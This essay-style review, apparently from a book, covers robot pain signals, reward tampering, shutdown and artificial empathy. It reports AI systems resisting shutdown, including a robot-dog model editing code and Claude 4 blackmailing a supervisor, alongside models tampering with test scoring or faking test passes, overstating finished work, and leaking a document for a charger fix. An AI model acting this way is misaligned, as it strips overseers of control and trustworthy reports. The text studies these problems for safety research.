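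### Judging plans by the present reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses tampering with the reward function separately from tampering with its input. Cutting the heat weight from 2 to 0 changes the function, while insulating the thermometer corrupts the input.

To protect the function, they develop an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007. An ordinary reward-maximising agent, making a plan at time k, adds up

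R(state at time t, reward function at time t)

over all the later times t. Schmidhuber's agent adds up

R(state at time t, reward function at time k)

Schmidhuber's agent evaluates every future state with its current reward function. If a plan deletes the heat penalty and then holds the motor at 90 degrees, an ordinary agent predicts no penalty, but Schmidhuber's agent still subtracts the full 2 points at each step, so it gains nothing from the deletion.

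Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1.

An ordinary agent's best plan is to set both values to +1 and then collect everything. For an agent that judges by its present function, the outcome depends on how it treats its own later actions. If it foresees that a corrected function would make it collect diamonds, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its present function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles. It passes the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds, as intended.

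Judging outcomes by the present function removes a machine's incentive to cheat, but if the machine foresees that the function may be changed, it can have an incentive to preserve a mistake in it. Everitt and colleagues note that this foresight makes a machine better at protecting the function from accidents but worse at letting the user change it.

The result holds only if the reward function scores nothing but states of the world and does not affect the world directly. If other agents could read the function, for example, the robot might rewrite it to look more cooperative. For the foresighted agent, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next. A robot with no incentive to change its reward function could still damage it by accident.

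Judging by the present function doesn't help with the thermometer, because if that function scores the reading, insulating the thermometer still scores well. Everitt and colleagues propose separate design principles for corrupted inputs, and conclude that the two sets of principles together can remove both incentives. They analyze what the reward gives an agent reason to do, and leave aside the possibility that training produces an agent with some other goal.

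### Tampering by trained systems

The clearest recent cases come from language models that write programs. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that some models had raised their scores by interfering with the scoring code or the timing of their programs. Changing the timer makes a slow program look fast, just as insulation between a motor and its heat sensor makes a hot motor look cool. These were tests, though, so the models weren't receiving the scores as reward.

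The Anthropic experiment described earlier, also from 2025, is closer to tampering with a reward, because the model cheated during training. One trick was to end the test program early with the exit code that signals success, so that the tests appeared to have passed. Training rewarded this, and the model did it more often. We would expect this from a model that aims at reward, but also from one that only has a habit that reward strengthened.

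Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a milder and more common problem. Current systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks. This misleads whoever reads their reports but doesn't alter the measuring instrument, so it is weaker evidence about tampering.

These cases show that an agent need not be idealised to interfere with a measurement. But the interference depended on access, since the models could reach the tests with the same tools they used for their work. A wheeled robot with no arm, for example, can't cover its thermometer, whatever it has learned.

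### Rewards that users can adjust

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, want the reward to keep changing. Their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that agents should learn from "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an action in the environment. The reward for a cake recipe is grounded if it comes from someone who ate the cake and said whether it was tasty, rather than from an expert who rated the recipe on paper. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object fooled a human judge, but a scale would have shown that the object was still on the table.

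No single measurement covers everything a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that selects and combines many of them. If a user asks for help with fitness, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent learns to increase this reward, while the user's reports of satisfaction gradually retrain the network that computes it. The agent can then learn a lot with little human feedback to guide it.

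In the warehouse, the reward might at first depend on parcels, motor heat and battery charge. If the night staff complained about noise, the network could add noise to the reward. LeCun's immutable cost couldn't add noise later if its designer had forgotten about it.

Silver and Sutton see this flexibility as a safety benefit. An agent that was making too many paperclips could have its reward changed at the first signs of human concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to people revising the goals they set for each other when someone exploits them, and add that, as with people, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

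Byrnes replied that grounded measurements can be gamed too. An agent rewarded for the number of steps its user takes could attach the step tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on the user's feedback, a sufficiently powerful agent could force the user to give good feedback. The paint shaker example raises the same problem as the thermometer case, and Byrnes is right that grounding a reward in an instrument doesn't protect the instrument from tampering.

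Byrnes also doubts that adjusting the mixture would help. He takes Silver and Sutton to mean a network that chooses weights for a hundred different measurements, though he admits this is a guess. He argues that if every possible mixture would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, no choice of weights can prevent it. This follows, but he supports the premise with only a handful of examples, which don't establish it for every mixture. A better argument is that feedback corrects the agent only after it has acted, which is too late if the action was to edit the reward function.

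Byrnes grants that trial and error works well for today's systems. If the warehouse robot starts blocking a doorway to avoid warm air, someone will notice and change the reward. His objection applies to agents that can anticipate the change and plan around it. He also considers rewarding an agent only for what happens in the next hour or so. He thinks this might reduce the danger, but would sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

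If the cost is immutable, the designer can't correct mistakes in it. A wrong threshold stays wrong, and a penalty that suited the old motor remains after the motor is replaced. Taken literally, LeCun's ban on outside modification would stop even the engineers from fixing this. An adjustable reward can be corrected, but it is not a fixed standard, because anything that changes the user's reports, including flattery and pressure, can change the reward. Everitt and colleagues call this problem feedback tampering. One of their remedies is an agent that treats feedback as evidence of what the user wants, and so has no reason to falsify it. But the designer has to specify how the feedback relates to the user's wishes, and if that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction.

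A designer can fix some signals and leave others adjustable. The temperature at which a motor winding's insulation fails is a physical property, and an embedded thermometer can show how close the winding is to it, so that limit can stay fixed as long as the motor is unchanged. How much noise is acceptable at night depends on who is working there, so it makes sense to let those people adjust that limit. For most robots, the engineers could keep both kinds of signal out of reach of the robot's own learning and revise them between versions. The robot would adapt somewhat more slowly, and the arrangement works only as long as it doesn't stop the engineers from making changes.

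## Self-protection and human control

To revise a robot's heat penalty, an engineer has to be able to stop the robot and change its code. A robot that acts to avoid pain might have a reason to prevent this. Byrnes makes an argument of this kind in his 2023 post about LeCun's agent, whose built-in cost includes "pain" and "hunger". It has four steps:

1. The robot acts to keep its pain and hunger low in the future as well as now.
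2. It foresees that people might hurt it or fail to recharge it.
3. It can find actions that would make it depend less on people.
4. So it has a reason to take those actions.

Byrnes suggests that such a machine might sweet-talk people into recharging it or, better still for the machine, get into a position where it can recharge without asking. He makes the same argument about curiosity, since people might not give the machine anything interesting to do.

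### How much foresight the argument needs

A reflex robot never reaches the second step. The warehouse robot's thermal cut-out responds to the motor's current temperature, so it would work the same way even if a technician unplugged the robot every night for years.

A robot that learns warning cues can develop some resistance to human control. If a technician's tests regularly overheat its motor, the robot may learn to back away from the technician. It would only need to predict a few seconds ahead, without understanding what a technician is. Backing away would make the robot harder to service, but the robot would have no plan to become independent.

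To make such a plan, the robot must represent people as causes of what happens to its battery, predict their decisions hours ahead, and give weight to pain that is hours away. The warehouse robot's discount factor was 0.99 per second, so a pain ten minutes away counted for about 0.24% as much as an immediate one, and a flat battery hours away counted for practically nothing. Byrnes is writing about future AIs that could do scientific research, and it is reasonable to assume this much foresight in them, but not in a parcel robot.

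Even then, it follows only that the robot has a reason to escape control. Other aims could outweigh that reason, including the social drives that LeCun also proposes.

### What pain adds to the usefulness of survival

A robot may have a reason to protect itself even without a pain signal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot in a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A robot whose only goal is to play chess has a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it can't play once it is off. Omohundro uses the same example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) against roboticists who reassure nervous onlookers by saying "We can always unplug it!"

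Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", although they have no set point. His abstract, posted in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), describes them as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) grants that they don't apply to some "perverse" goals, such as turning yourself off, but Omohundro thinks such goals are irrelevant to most real systems.

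The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that survival can help with one goal and hinder another. Suppose a robot aims to deliver parcels and to respect its staff's wishes. If it resists being switched off, it can deliver more parcels, but it goes against the staff's wishes. We can't predict what it will do without knowing all its goals and how much each one counts.

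A robot that pursues survival only as a means to another goal also has no reason to survive once survival stops serving that goal. For example, a warehouse robot whose only goal is to ship parcels has no reason to resist being scrapped when there are no more parcels to ship, whereas a robot with a built-in aim to survive still would. Man and Damasio's proposal for robots that must keep themselves in working order is closer to the second kind.

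A pain signal is different from an aim to survive and can even work against it. A robot that receives penalties and no rewards would score best if someone switched it off, because the penalties would then stop. Shutdown would lower the warehouse robot's score only because its deliveries usually bring more reward than penalty. The effect of shutdown also depends heavily on how the designer scores the time afterward. A planner that scores predicted states might penalize a flat battery even though the robot would no longer be running.

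Pain does give a robot a reason to avoid particular kinds of treatment. Suppose an engineer tests the motor by overloading it for ten minutes every morning before work starts. If this doesn't shorten the motor's life, a robot that cares only about parcels has no reason to avoid the test, but a robot with a heat penalty does. Pain can also make a robot protect itself when it can't plan far enough ahead to work out that it needs to survive. A capable planner would probably have a reason to protect itself without pain, so a pain signal changes self-protection most in simple robots, which people can easily control.

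### Kind treatment and missing drives

Byrnes argues that treating AIs well is not enough to make them good assistants. People feel pain and hunger too and still make good assistants, he says, but most people also have built-in motives for kindness, friendship and following norms. Someone without those motives might be pleasant to people who treat them well, but only as long as it benefits them.

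Good treatment also has to be very reliable to remove the incentive. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the night staff will forget to plug the robot in, and the robot loses 10 points if its battery goes flat. The expected loss is 0.1 points, so the robot gains by taking any precaution that loses it fewer points than that, such as blocking the aisle beside a socket. A charging dock that the robot can use at any time would solve this problem. But people would still need to switch the robot off sometimes, and some repairs and tests would still trigger its pain signal.

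Another reply is to leave the drives out. Byrnes thinks an AI of the kind LeCun describes may need curiosity to work at all, and that many useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, would also give it reasons to seek control. His answer repeats Omohundro's argument, so it is convincing for capable planners. But a parcel robot can't plan to escape control, so leaving out its heat penalty would burn out more motors without giving its owner any more control.

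### Ranking self-protection below obedience

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his 1942 story *Runaround*, include self-protection but rank it last. The First Law forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. The Second requires it to obey people unless this would break the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless this would break either of the others.

In Asimov's *Runaround*, the laws behave like weights rather than a strict ranking. Speedy, an expensive robot with an unusually strong Third Law (self-protection), receives a casual order to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool on Mercury. Under a strict ranking, Speedy would obey and go to the pool. Instead, it circles the pool at the distance where the weak order and the strong self-protection balance.

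Strictly ranking obedience above self-protection also causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. If one route gives a 99.0% chance of carrying out an order and another gives 99.1%, the robot must take the second, even if that route ruins its motor. Self-protection then affects the choice only when the chances are exactly equal. The designer could tell the robot to treat small differences as ties, but setting the threshold again requires weighing obedience against damage.

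The robot could also avoid orders without disobeying any, for example by staying out of earshot. Thorstad therefore lists two requirements for a machine that people can shut down: it shuts down when they ask, and it doesn't try to stop them from asking.

### An order to enter a hot room

Suppose a supervisor orders the warehouse robot into the boiler room, either to rescue someone who has collapsed or to fetch a coat. The trip would heat its motor to 115 degrees. Under the heat penalty described earlier, with a weight of 2, the robot would lose about 3.7 points. The designer has assigned 1,000 points to rescuing a person, which is far more than the penalty, and 1 point to fetching an object, which is less.

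| How the robot treats heat | Ordered to fetch the person | Ordered to fetch the coat |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex: the motor stops at 110 degrees | goes in and stalls | goes in and stalls |
| Price: heat costs points | goes in | refuses |
| Limit: no trip that heats the motor above 69 degrees | refuses | refuses |
| Ranked rule: obedience comes before self-protection | goes in | goes in |

The reflex does worst in the rescue, because the robot may stall with the person on board. The robots with a damage penalty or a ranked rule would have the same problem if the designer left the same cut-out active in them.

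Weighing damage against the value of each order gives the most sensible results, but only because the designer thought of rescues and gave them a high value. If every order were worth 4 points, like an ordinary parcel, the robot would fetch the coat as readily as the person. At 3 points, it would leave both. This method also lets the robot refuse a direct order, which the ranked rule doesn't. Someone who cares most about human control might prefer the ranked rule, even if it ruins a few motors.

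The robot with the ranked rule still has a reason to look after its motor on the way, because if the motor fails inside, nobody gets out. The robot protects itself in order to obey, and to do so it needs only a forecast of when the motor will fail.

The nearest experiment to this case is in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), which put language models in a simulated world. Each agent's energy fell as it acted, and the simulation removed the agent when its energy reached zero. The prompts did not tell the agents to survive. When told to fetch treasure by a safe path, seven of the eight models complied every time. When the path led through lethal poison, three models always complied, one complied 83% of the time, and four complied 33% of the time. These figures are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests about six trials per model.

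Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on huge amounts of data has given the models habits that favour survival. But an agent might instead have refused because it foresaw that it couldn't fetch the treasure. The three models that always complied got only about half as far through the poison as on the safe path, presumably because the poison killed them.

The agents had no built-in pain signal. Their energy was a number in the text they read, and no penalty depended on it. Wording also made a large difference in another of the experiments, where two agents were short of energy. One model, GPT-4o, attacked the other agent for its energy in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the prompt described the situation as a game. A penalty computed from an energy sensor wouldn't change with the prompt's wording.

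### Counting only present damage

Byrnes's argument depends on the robot's forecasts, so a designer might make the pain signal respond only to damage happening now. The prospect of a flat battery tonight would then give the robot no reason to act this morning. But the robot would also lose its reason to take the corridor instead of the ramp when carrying a heavy parcel. It would register the heat only halfway up the ramp, when it might have no good options left.

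A forecast that reaches only a minute or two ahead would cover the ramp but not the evening, which seems a good compromise for a parcel robot. But it would still cover the moment when a technician reaches for the robot to run a painful test, so the robot might roll away. It also wouldn't keep a robot with longer-term goals from protecting itself, since a plan to deliver parcels next week depends on the robot still running then.

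### Indifference to interruption

A designer can also try to keep interruptions out of what the robot learns, instead of shortening the forecast. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If an interrupted trip earns no reward, trips outside earn 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners care more about the boxes outside. Orseau and Armstrong warn that in other cases a robot might learn to disable the stop button.

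An interruption can be modelled as a temporary takeover of the robot's behaviour, during which it follows a fixed policy such as "stop". Whether this biases the robot's learning depends on the algorithm. SAIL uses a form of Q-learning, which updates an action's value using the estimated value of the best next action, while Sarsa, another common algorithm, uses that of the next action the robot actually takes.

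Suppose that once the robot reaches the doorway, carrying on is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. Q-learning gives going to the doorway a value of 0.9, however often people stop the robot there. If they stop it half the time, Sarsa gives going to the doorway a value of only 0.45. Sorting indoors is worth 0.6, so the Sarsa robot stays in and the Q-learning robot goes out. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by making it learn from the action it would have chosen if nobody had interrupted it.

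Even if stopping triggered a pain signal worth −5, Q-learning would still assign going to the doorway a value of 0.9, because the best action there is still to carry on. So a robot that receives a pain signal when stopped would not necessarily learn to avoid the places where people stop it.

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, a robot that can get from any of them to any other, and endless exploration. The interruptions must also sometimes fail to take effect, though less and less often over time. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for an idealised agent in a much wider class of environments, but they don't know whether all learning algorithms can easily be given this property. They name policy search, which adjusts the policy directly, as an open case.

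The method also covers only interruptions that override the robot's own actions. If someone forgets to recharge the robot, that is an event in its environment, and the robot learns from it as it would from any other. Indifference to interruption therefore addresses the stop button but does not answer Byrnes's argument from hunger.

A robot that acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again also doesn't prepare for interruptions. If the warehouse shuts it down every night at 2 a.m., it may still be halfway up a ramp when that happens. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may require a completely different solution.

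Thorstad shows that a more general indifference can make agents perform worse. He discusses a method by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In his example, an agent has two steps in which to collect coins and can press a button to get three more steps. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects a second coin, but an indifferent agent chooses at random between the short run and the long one, however many coins the extra time would bring. A warehouse robot trained this way might not recharge, since a full battery mainly gives it a longer working day, whereas a battery drive would push it to recharge.

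Thorstad points out that an agent can prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop when someone asks. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the street but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on could do harm. This is a good reply for a machine that cares about harm to people or about their wishes. But if a robot's penalties depend only on heat and charge, learning that it is about to hurt someone doesn't change those penalties.

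### Agents that resisted shutdown

Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, tested whether a language model controlling a physical robot dog would resist shutdown. According to its *Technical Report*, the model's task was to patrol a room that contained a button for shutting the dog down. When the model saw a person press the button through the dog's camera, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the relevant code. This happened in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common, but didn't eliminate it in simulation.

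Ten trials are too few to give a reliable rate for the real robot. The report's summary mentions no pain signal or battery drive, so the most natural explanation is that the model was trying to finish its patrol. That explanation fits Omohundro's argument, although the model could also have been imitating behaviour from its training text. To find out whether a pain signal makes resistance more likely, researchers would have to test the same robot with and without one.

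Thorstad describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which the company's model Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model, which had no body to protect and no built-in pain signal, threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In April 2026, Rogelberg's *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* reported on a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model. A signal that tracks a machine's own damage wouldn't explain why the chatbots resisted deleting a different model.

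Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues tested a situation closer to Byrnes's case of hunger in *Butter-Bench* (2025). They let language models control a wheeled robot, ran its battery low and led the models to believe that the charger was broken. They then offered to fix the charger in exchange for a confidential document from someone's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, though Sharrock and colleagues think it may not have understood that the document was confidential. The model could check the battery level but had no built-in drive to keep the battery charged. Such a drive might make a robot easier to bribe, because anyone who controlled the charger would have something to offer it.

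The same robot showed the danger of too little self-protection. It drove down stairs until the researchers told the model that it had wheels. The model then avoided stairs, but it drove over the edge of some while moving closer to photograph them as a warning. A reflex that stops the wheels at a drop could prevent such a fall without giving the robot any reason to resist its operators.

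## Whether a robot's own pain could lead it to care about others

A reflex that keeps a robot from falling down stairs doesn't make it protect other people. The warehouse robot's heat and current penalties have the same limitation. If the robot jams a wheel against someone's foot, its current sensor detects the strain on the motor but not the injury to the foot. The designer could add penalties for hurting people, but would have to think of every way the robot could do so.

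Several researchers hope that a robot with pain of its own could come to care about the pain of others, as they think people do. Their proposals have four steps in common:

1. The robot has a pain signal of its own.
2. It recognises when someone else is in pain.
3. The other's pain is bad for the robot too.
4. The robot acts to relieve that pain.

### From a robot's body to its morals

In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (2016), Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues reject rules like Asimov's because a robot would have to understand the rules fully and perceive every situation correctly. They want the robot's sense of good and bad to start from the needs of its own body. In their main example, a robot watches one person hit another and hears the victim cry out. The robot should respond with something like anger or compassion, work out who is responsible,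 and step in.

Balkenius and colleagues represent an emotion by four numbers, for hope, fear, frustration and relief. Hope and relief add to the emotion's overall value, while fear and frustration subtract from it. They treat pride as the expectation of praise and shame as the expectation of contempt. When the robot sees someone hit another person and hears a cry, it lowers the value it gives to hitting, just as it would if it had hit someone itself and the result had been bad. Later it can predict how people will react and mirror those reactions in its own emotional system. They call this empathy, and they call it compassion if the robot also chooses actions that help.

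But the robot has a reason to lower the value of hitting only if someone else's cry already counts as a bad result. The learning rule therefore depends on the third step and doesn't explain it. A robot indifferent to cries could watch the same scene and learn only that hitting people makes them cry out.

Balkenius and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. Their robot would find it hard to learn why raising a flag upside down offends people, because the offence depends on what the flag symbolises. It would pick up its morals from the people around it, who may set a bad example. They cite a 1961 experiment in which children who had watched someone attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves. They would still call such a robot moral, in the sense that it acts consistently on its own appraisals, and they leave what is ultimately right to philosophers. Their paper presents a framework,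 and they didn't build the robot.

Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, proposes in *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots* (2019) to give robots a nervous system for pain and then let them develop mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same. He expects that mirror neurons would let a robot feel others' pain, and that empathy and a simple morality would follow. He thinks the robot might then deserve moral consideration itself.

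Asada draws on a 2004 brain-imaging study by Tania Singer and colleagues, in which people watched loved ones in pain. The observers' brains responded in areas linked to the unpleasantness of pain, but not in those that register its sensory qualities. This fits the third step well, because a robot doesn't need to know exactly what a burn feels like if it shares what is bad about it.

The hardware is at a much earlier stage. Asada's group built a soft touch sensor from a silicone cylinder with a disc of iron particles inside and four flat coils underneath. Touching the sensor moves the disc, and the resulting change in the coils' electrical properties shows the force and direction of the pressure. A rubbing finger produces a smooth signal, while a hammer produces a sharp one. In Asada's design, the robot would learn that rubbing a sore spot weakens the pain signal, as it does in people. It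 could later use that knowledge to relieve someone else's pain.

Asada lists three unsolved problems: linking a painful touch to an unpleasant state, recalling that state when someone else is hurt, and choosing an action that helps. He calls the part about moral behaviour "a story of fantasy". Yue (2022), in *The Making of Imago Hominis*, objects that Asada has no empirical evidence even for his first two steps, which are that a robot with such a nervous system would feel pain and that it could become aware of other people's suffering. Yue is right that there is no evidence the robot would feel pain, but its awareness of others' suffering is easier to test if awareness means only detecting suffering and responding to it.

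In February 2020 Asada reported that his group had connected its touch sensors to Affetto, a realistic robotic child's head. Science News' *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward 'feeling' pain* reports that the system turns touch and pain signals into facial expressions. Antonio Damasio compared it to a robot that smiles when you talk to it. He called it a way for a machine to communicate with a person, which is "not the same thing" as a machine that computes some kind of internal experience. Affetto has a pain signal, which is the first step, but helping people recognise its pain doesn't help it recognise theirs.

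Damasio and Kingson Man, who in 2019 proposed building vulnerable robots, also co-wrote *Preventing antisocial robots* with Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023). They object that work on artificial empathy concentrates on identifying emotions and performing suitable responses. They think this promotes sociopathic behaviour, and that only an "artificially vulnerable" AI with full empathy would be safe. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable quotes Damasio as saying that an empathic AI must plan and behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

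That is a good statement of the third step, but vulnerability isn't enough to produce it. A robot that can break has a reason to look after its own body, but not yet anyone else's. Crable describes a version in which undesired actions upset the machine's internal balance and good ones restore it. The designer would then have to decide which actions were good, and so would again be listing ways of hurting people.

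### Seeing hunger and sharing it

Man has also tested the third step in simulation. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, he and Naoto Yoshida modelled an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food, and its partner can't reach any. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each time step. The possessor can eat, which restores its own energy, or pass the food, which restores its partner's. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten time steps in a row.

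An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, and the possessor earns reward by reducing its drive. In some runs the possessor could see its partner's energy. In others, Yoshida and Man made part of the partner's drive count as the possessor's own:

possessor's total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

If both agents are low on energy, eating the food reduces this total by about 2.9 and passing it reduces the total by about 1.5, so the agent with the food should eat first. Once its own energy is high, it gains little by eating and about 1.5 by feeding a hungry partner, minus a small amount for the chance that its own energy drops in the meantime.

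A possessor that could see its partner's hunger but didn't share it rarely passed food, and did no better than one that couldn't see the hunger. With the shared drive, the possessor fed its partner and both lasted much longer. A possessor with the shared drive passed food often even when it couldn't see whether its partner needed it, and passed food more selectively when it could see its partner's energy. Yoshida and Man found the same need for a shared drive in two larger simulated worlds where agents had to carry the food. In one of them, an agent whose energy dropped too far couldn't move until the other fed it.

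Most of this is to be expected from the equation. Without the second term, nothing that happens to the partner changes the possessor's drive, so knowing that the partner is hungry gives the possessor no reason to act. Similarly, a warehouse robot without such a term would have no reason to act on people's expressions, even if it could identify every one perfectly.

Outside a simulation, nobody can give a robot an exact reading of someone else's hunger. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent a kind of face, five visible numbers that a fixed network computes from its energy. The possessor learned to work back from its own face to its own energy, then used the same method on its partner's face. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived in one of the larger worlds:

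| | Sees partner's face | Shares partner's estimated drive | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned to read its own face | 356 | 2,147 | 2,625 |
| Hasn't learned to read faces | 368 | 1,628 | 1,125 |

Learning to read faces helped only the agents with a shared drive. Even without learning this, those agents did surprisingly well, which Yoshida and Man say needs more study. The untrained agents' results also varied a great deal.

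This method works because both agents have the same kind of face. The warehouse robot doesn't wince when its motor gets hot, so it can't learn from its own body what a person's wince means. Affetto's expressions might help, since a robot that winced when its sensors registered a hard blow could compare its own face with a person's. But an engineer would have chosen the expression for each signal, so the robot's understanding of pain would depend on that choice at least as much as on its own body.

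Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, used a different kind of agent, whose planner scores only the agent's own predicted internal state. In a one-step version of the food problem, the agent started to pass food when the coupling strength reached about 0.91. In a longer task, agents with the coupling fetched food and carried it to their partner, but they stopped helping when Sanyal switched off the coupling or shuffled the partner's signal. When an agent's own body used more energy, the coupling no longer guaranteed a rescue.

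A shared drive therefore makes another's distress one more weighted penalty in this kind of design. Suppose a second warehouse robot has stalled on the ramp, and its hot motor gives it a 2-point penalty. With a coupling of 0.5, the first robot has a 1-point penalty for as long as it leaves the other there. It will push the other robot to level ground if the strain on its own motor adds a penalty of 0.8 points, but not if it adds 1.2.

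In *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022) built all four steps into one simulated agent on a grid. When the agent hits a dangerous object, its controls go wrong, so a command to move right moves it left. This mismatch between command and movement triggers a pain signal, which turns the agent red. The agent sees its own colour, and over 100 rounds of training, the sight of red becomes linked to the neurons that fire when it is in pain.

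A second agent then gets hurt behind a wall and turns red. Seeing this makes the first agent's pain neurons fire, and through reinforcement learning the first agent finds a switch that opens the wall. The second agent escapes and recovers, which ends the first agent's pain too. A separate group of neurons responds only to the first agent's own actions. This allows its network to distinguish the first agent's pain from the second's, so the first agent doesn't turn red when it sees the other hurt.

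The first agent's shared pain depends on the colour red. Rescuing the injured agent would end that pain, but so would painting it green or, if the first agent could do that, looking away. Neither alternative seems to exist in the grid that Feng and colleagues describe, so the rescue doesn't show which of the three the agent would have preferred. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), shared distress did lead an agent to protect itself. One pathway in its network responded to its own distress and another's without distinguishing them, and triggered a leap that saved the agent's own energy. Other pathways in the same network led the agent to help.

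A robot could also tamper with shared pain. It detects another person's pain from their face or voice, so it could lower its own pain signal by helping them or by making them stop crying out.

### A score for human happiness

LeCun's proposed agent has built-in social drives as well as pain and hunger. The quantity it tries to minimize would fall when it perceived joy in people nearby and rise when it perceived their pain. LeCun describes these drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes tried to work out what an engineer would have to build.

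In his version, people watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are experiencing joy, whether it is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. The score is a weighted average of these ratings, with pain counting negatively. Engineers train a neural network to predict the score from the video, then freeze the network and add it to the intrinsic cost.

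Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips until, in their delirium, they thank it for leaving the drips on. This scene would get the highest score on all five questions even if the network made no mistakes, because the people really are praising the AI and aren't in pain. The questions leave out most of what matters to people, including whether they agreed to be treated this way.

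He doesn't claim the AI would necessarily want this, since people can avoid drugs they would find rewarding. But he sees no good reason to rule it out, and thinks a failure of this general kind is fairly likely.

A system can also raise the score by fooling the network, as with the strangely textured films of happy people that Byrnes describes. He points out that the frozen score may be wrong about scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic about plans unlike any the AI has tried. An AI that can invent new technology has a huge range of plans to choose from. Since it looks for the plan with the lowest predicted cost, it will tend to find plans that its score or critic is wrong about.

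Byrnes grants that basing the score on the AI's understanding of the situation, instead of on video frames, might make the network harder to fool, but he thinks it would also make the ratings harder to assign. Someone can feel physically good while being deeply distressed, and the right score would depend on which of these the AI was representing at that moment. Engineers could also add scenes of drugged people to the training data with low ratings, which would help with drugs but not with problems nobody had thought of.

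The simulated food-sharers avoided this problem because energy was their partner's only need. A robot that shared a person's hunger would have a reason to keep that person fed, but no reason to let them choose what to eat. Current robots can't plan anything as elaborate as Byrnes's example, so a parcel robot with a built-in happiness score would be more likely to neglect its deliveries and stay near the staff canteen.

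### Sympathy and approval as rewards

Byrnes has since tried to describe people's social rewards, as a guide to what engineers might build. In essays from 2025, he distinguishes two. "Sympathy reward" makes us feel good when someone we care about seems happy and bad when they seem to suffer. "Approval reward" makes us feel good when other people seem to think well of us.

He suggests that noticing another person's feeling sets off a brief, faint version of the same reaction in the observer. A built-in circuit detects that the observer is thinking about someone else and treats the reaction differently for a friend and an enemy, so an enemy's pain can be pleasant. If this is right, a robot could pass the first two steps perfectly and then enjoy the suffering it recognised, so the designer has to get both the sign and the size of the third step right.

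Sympathy reward also has side effects in people who are not cruel. When they can't easily relieve others' suffering, it gives them a reason to look away or to think of the sufferers as less than fully human, because either reduces their own discomfort. Looking away in these cases is similar to looking away from the red agent.

Approval reward explains some behavior that sympathy doesn't. People imagine how others would judge them, so they may feel pride or follow a norm when nobody is watching. Approval reward also differs from LeCun's idea of a reward for praise. A machine that wanted to hear praise could get it by threatening someone, but a person who wants to be admired gets little satisfaction from a compliment they know is forced. However, approval reward also leads people to seek status, and an AI that wanted a good reputation could get one by hiding its mistakes.

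Byrnes thinks approval reward does much to stop people from pursuing their goals ruthlessly, and he doesn't expect future AIs to have it unless someone builds it in. Nobody has yet turned either reward into code that would reliably make a capable AI care about people. Byrnes called for a new field of "reward function design" in December 2025 and posted further notes on human-like social drives in July 2026.

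### Maternal instincts and guardrails

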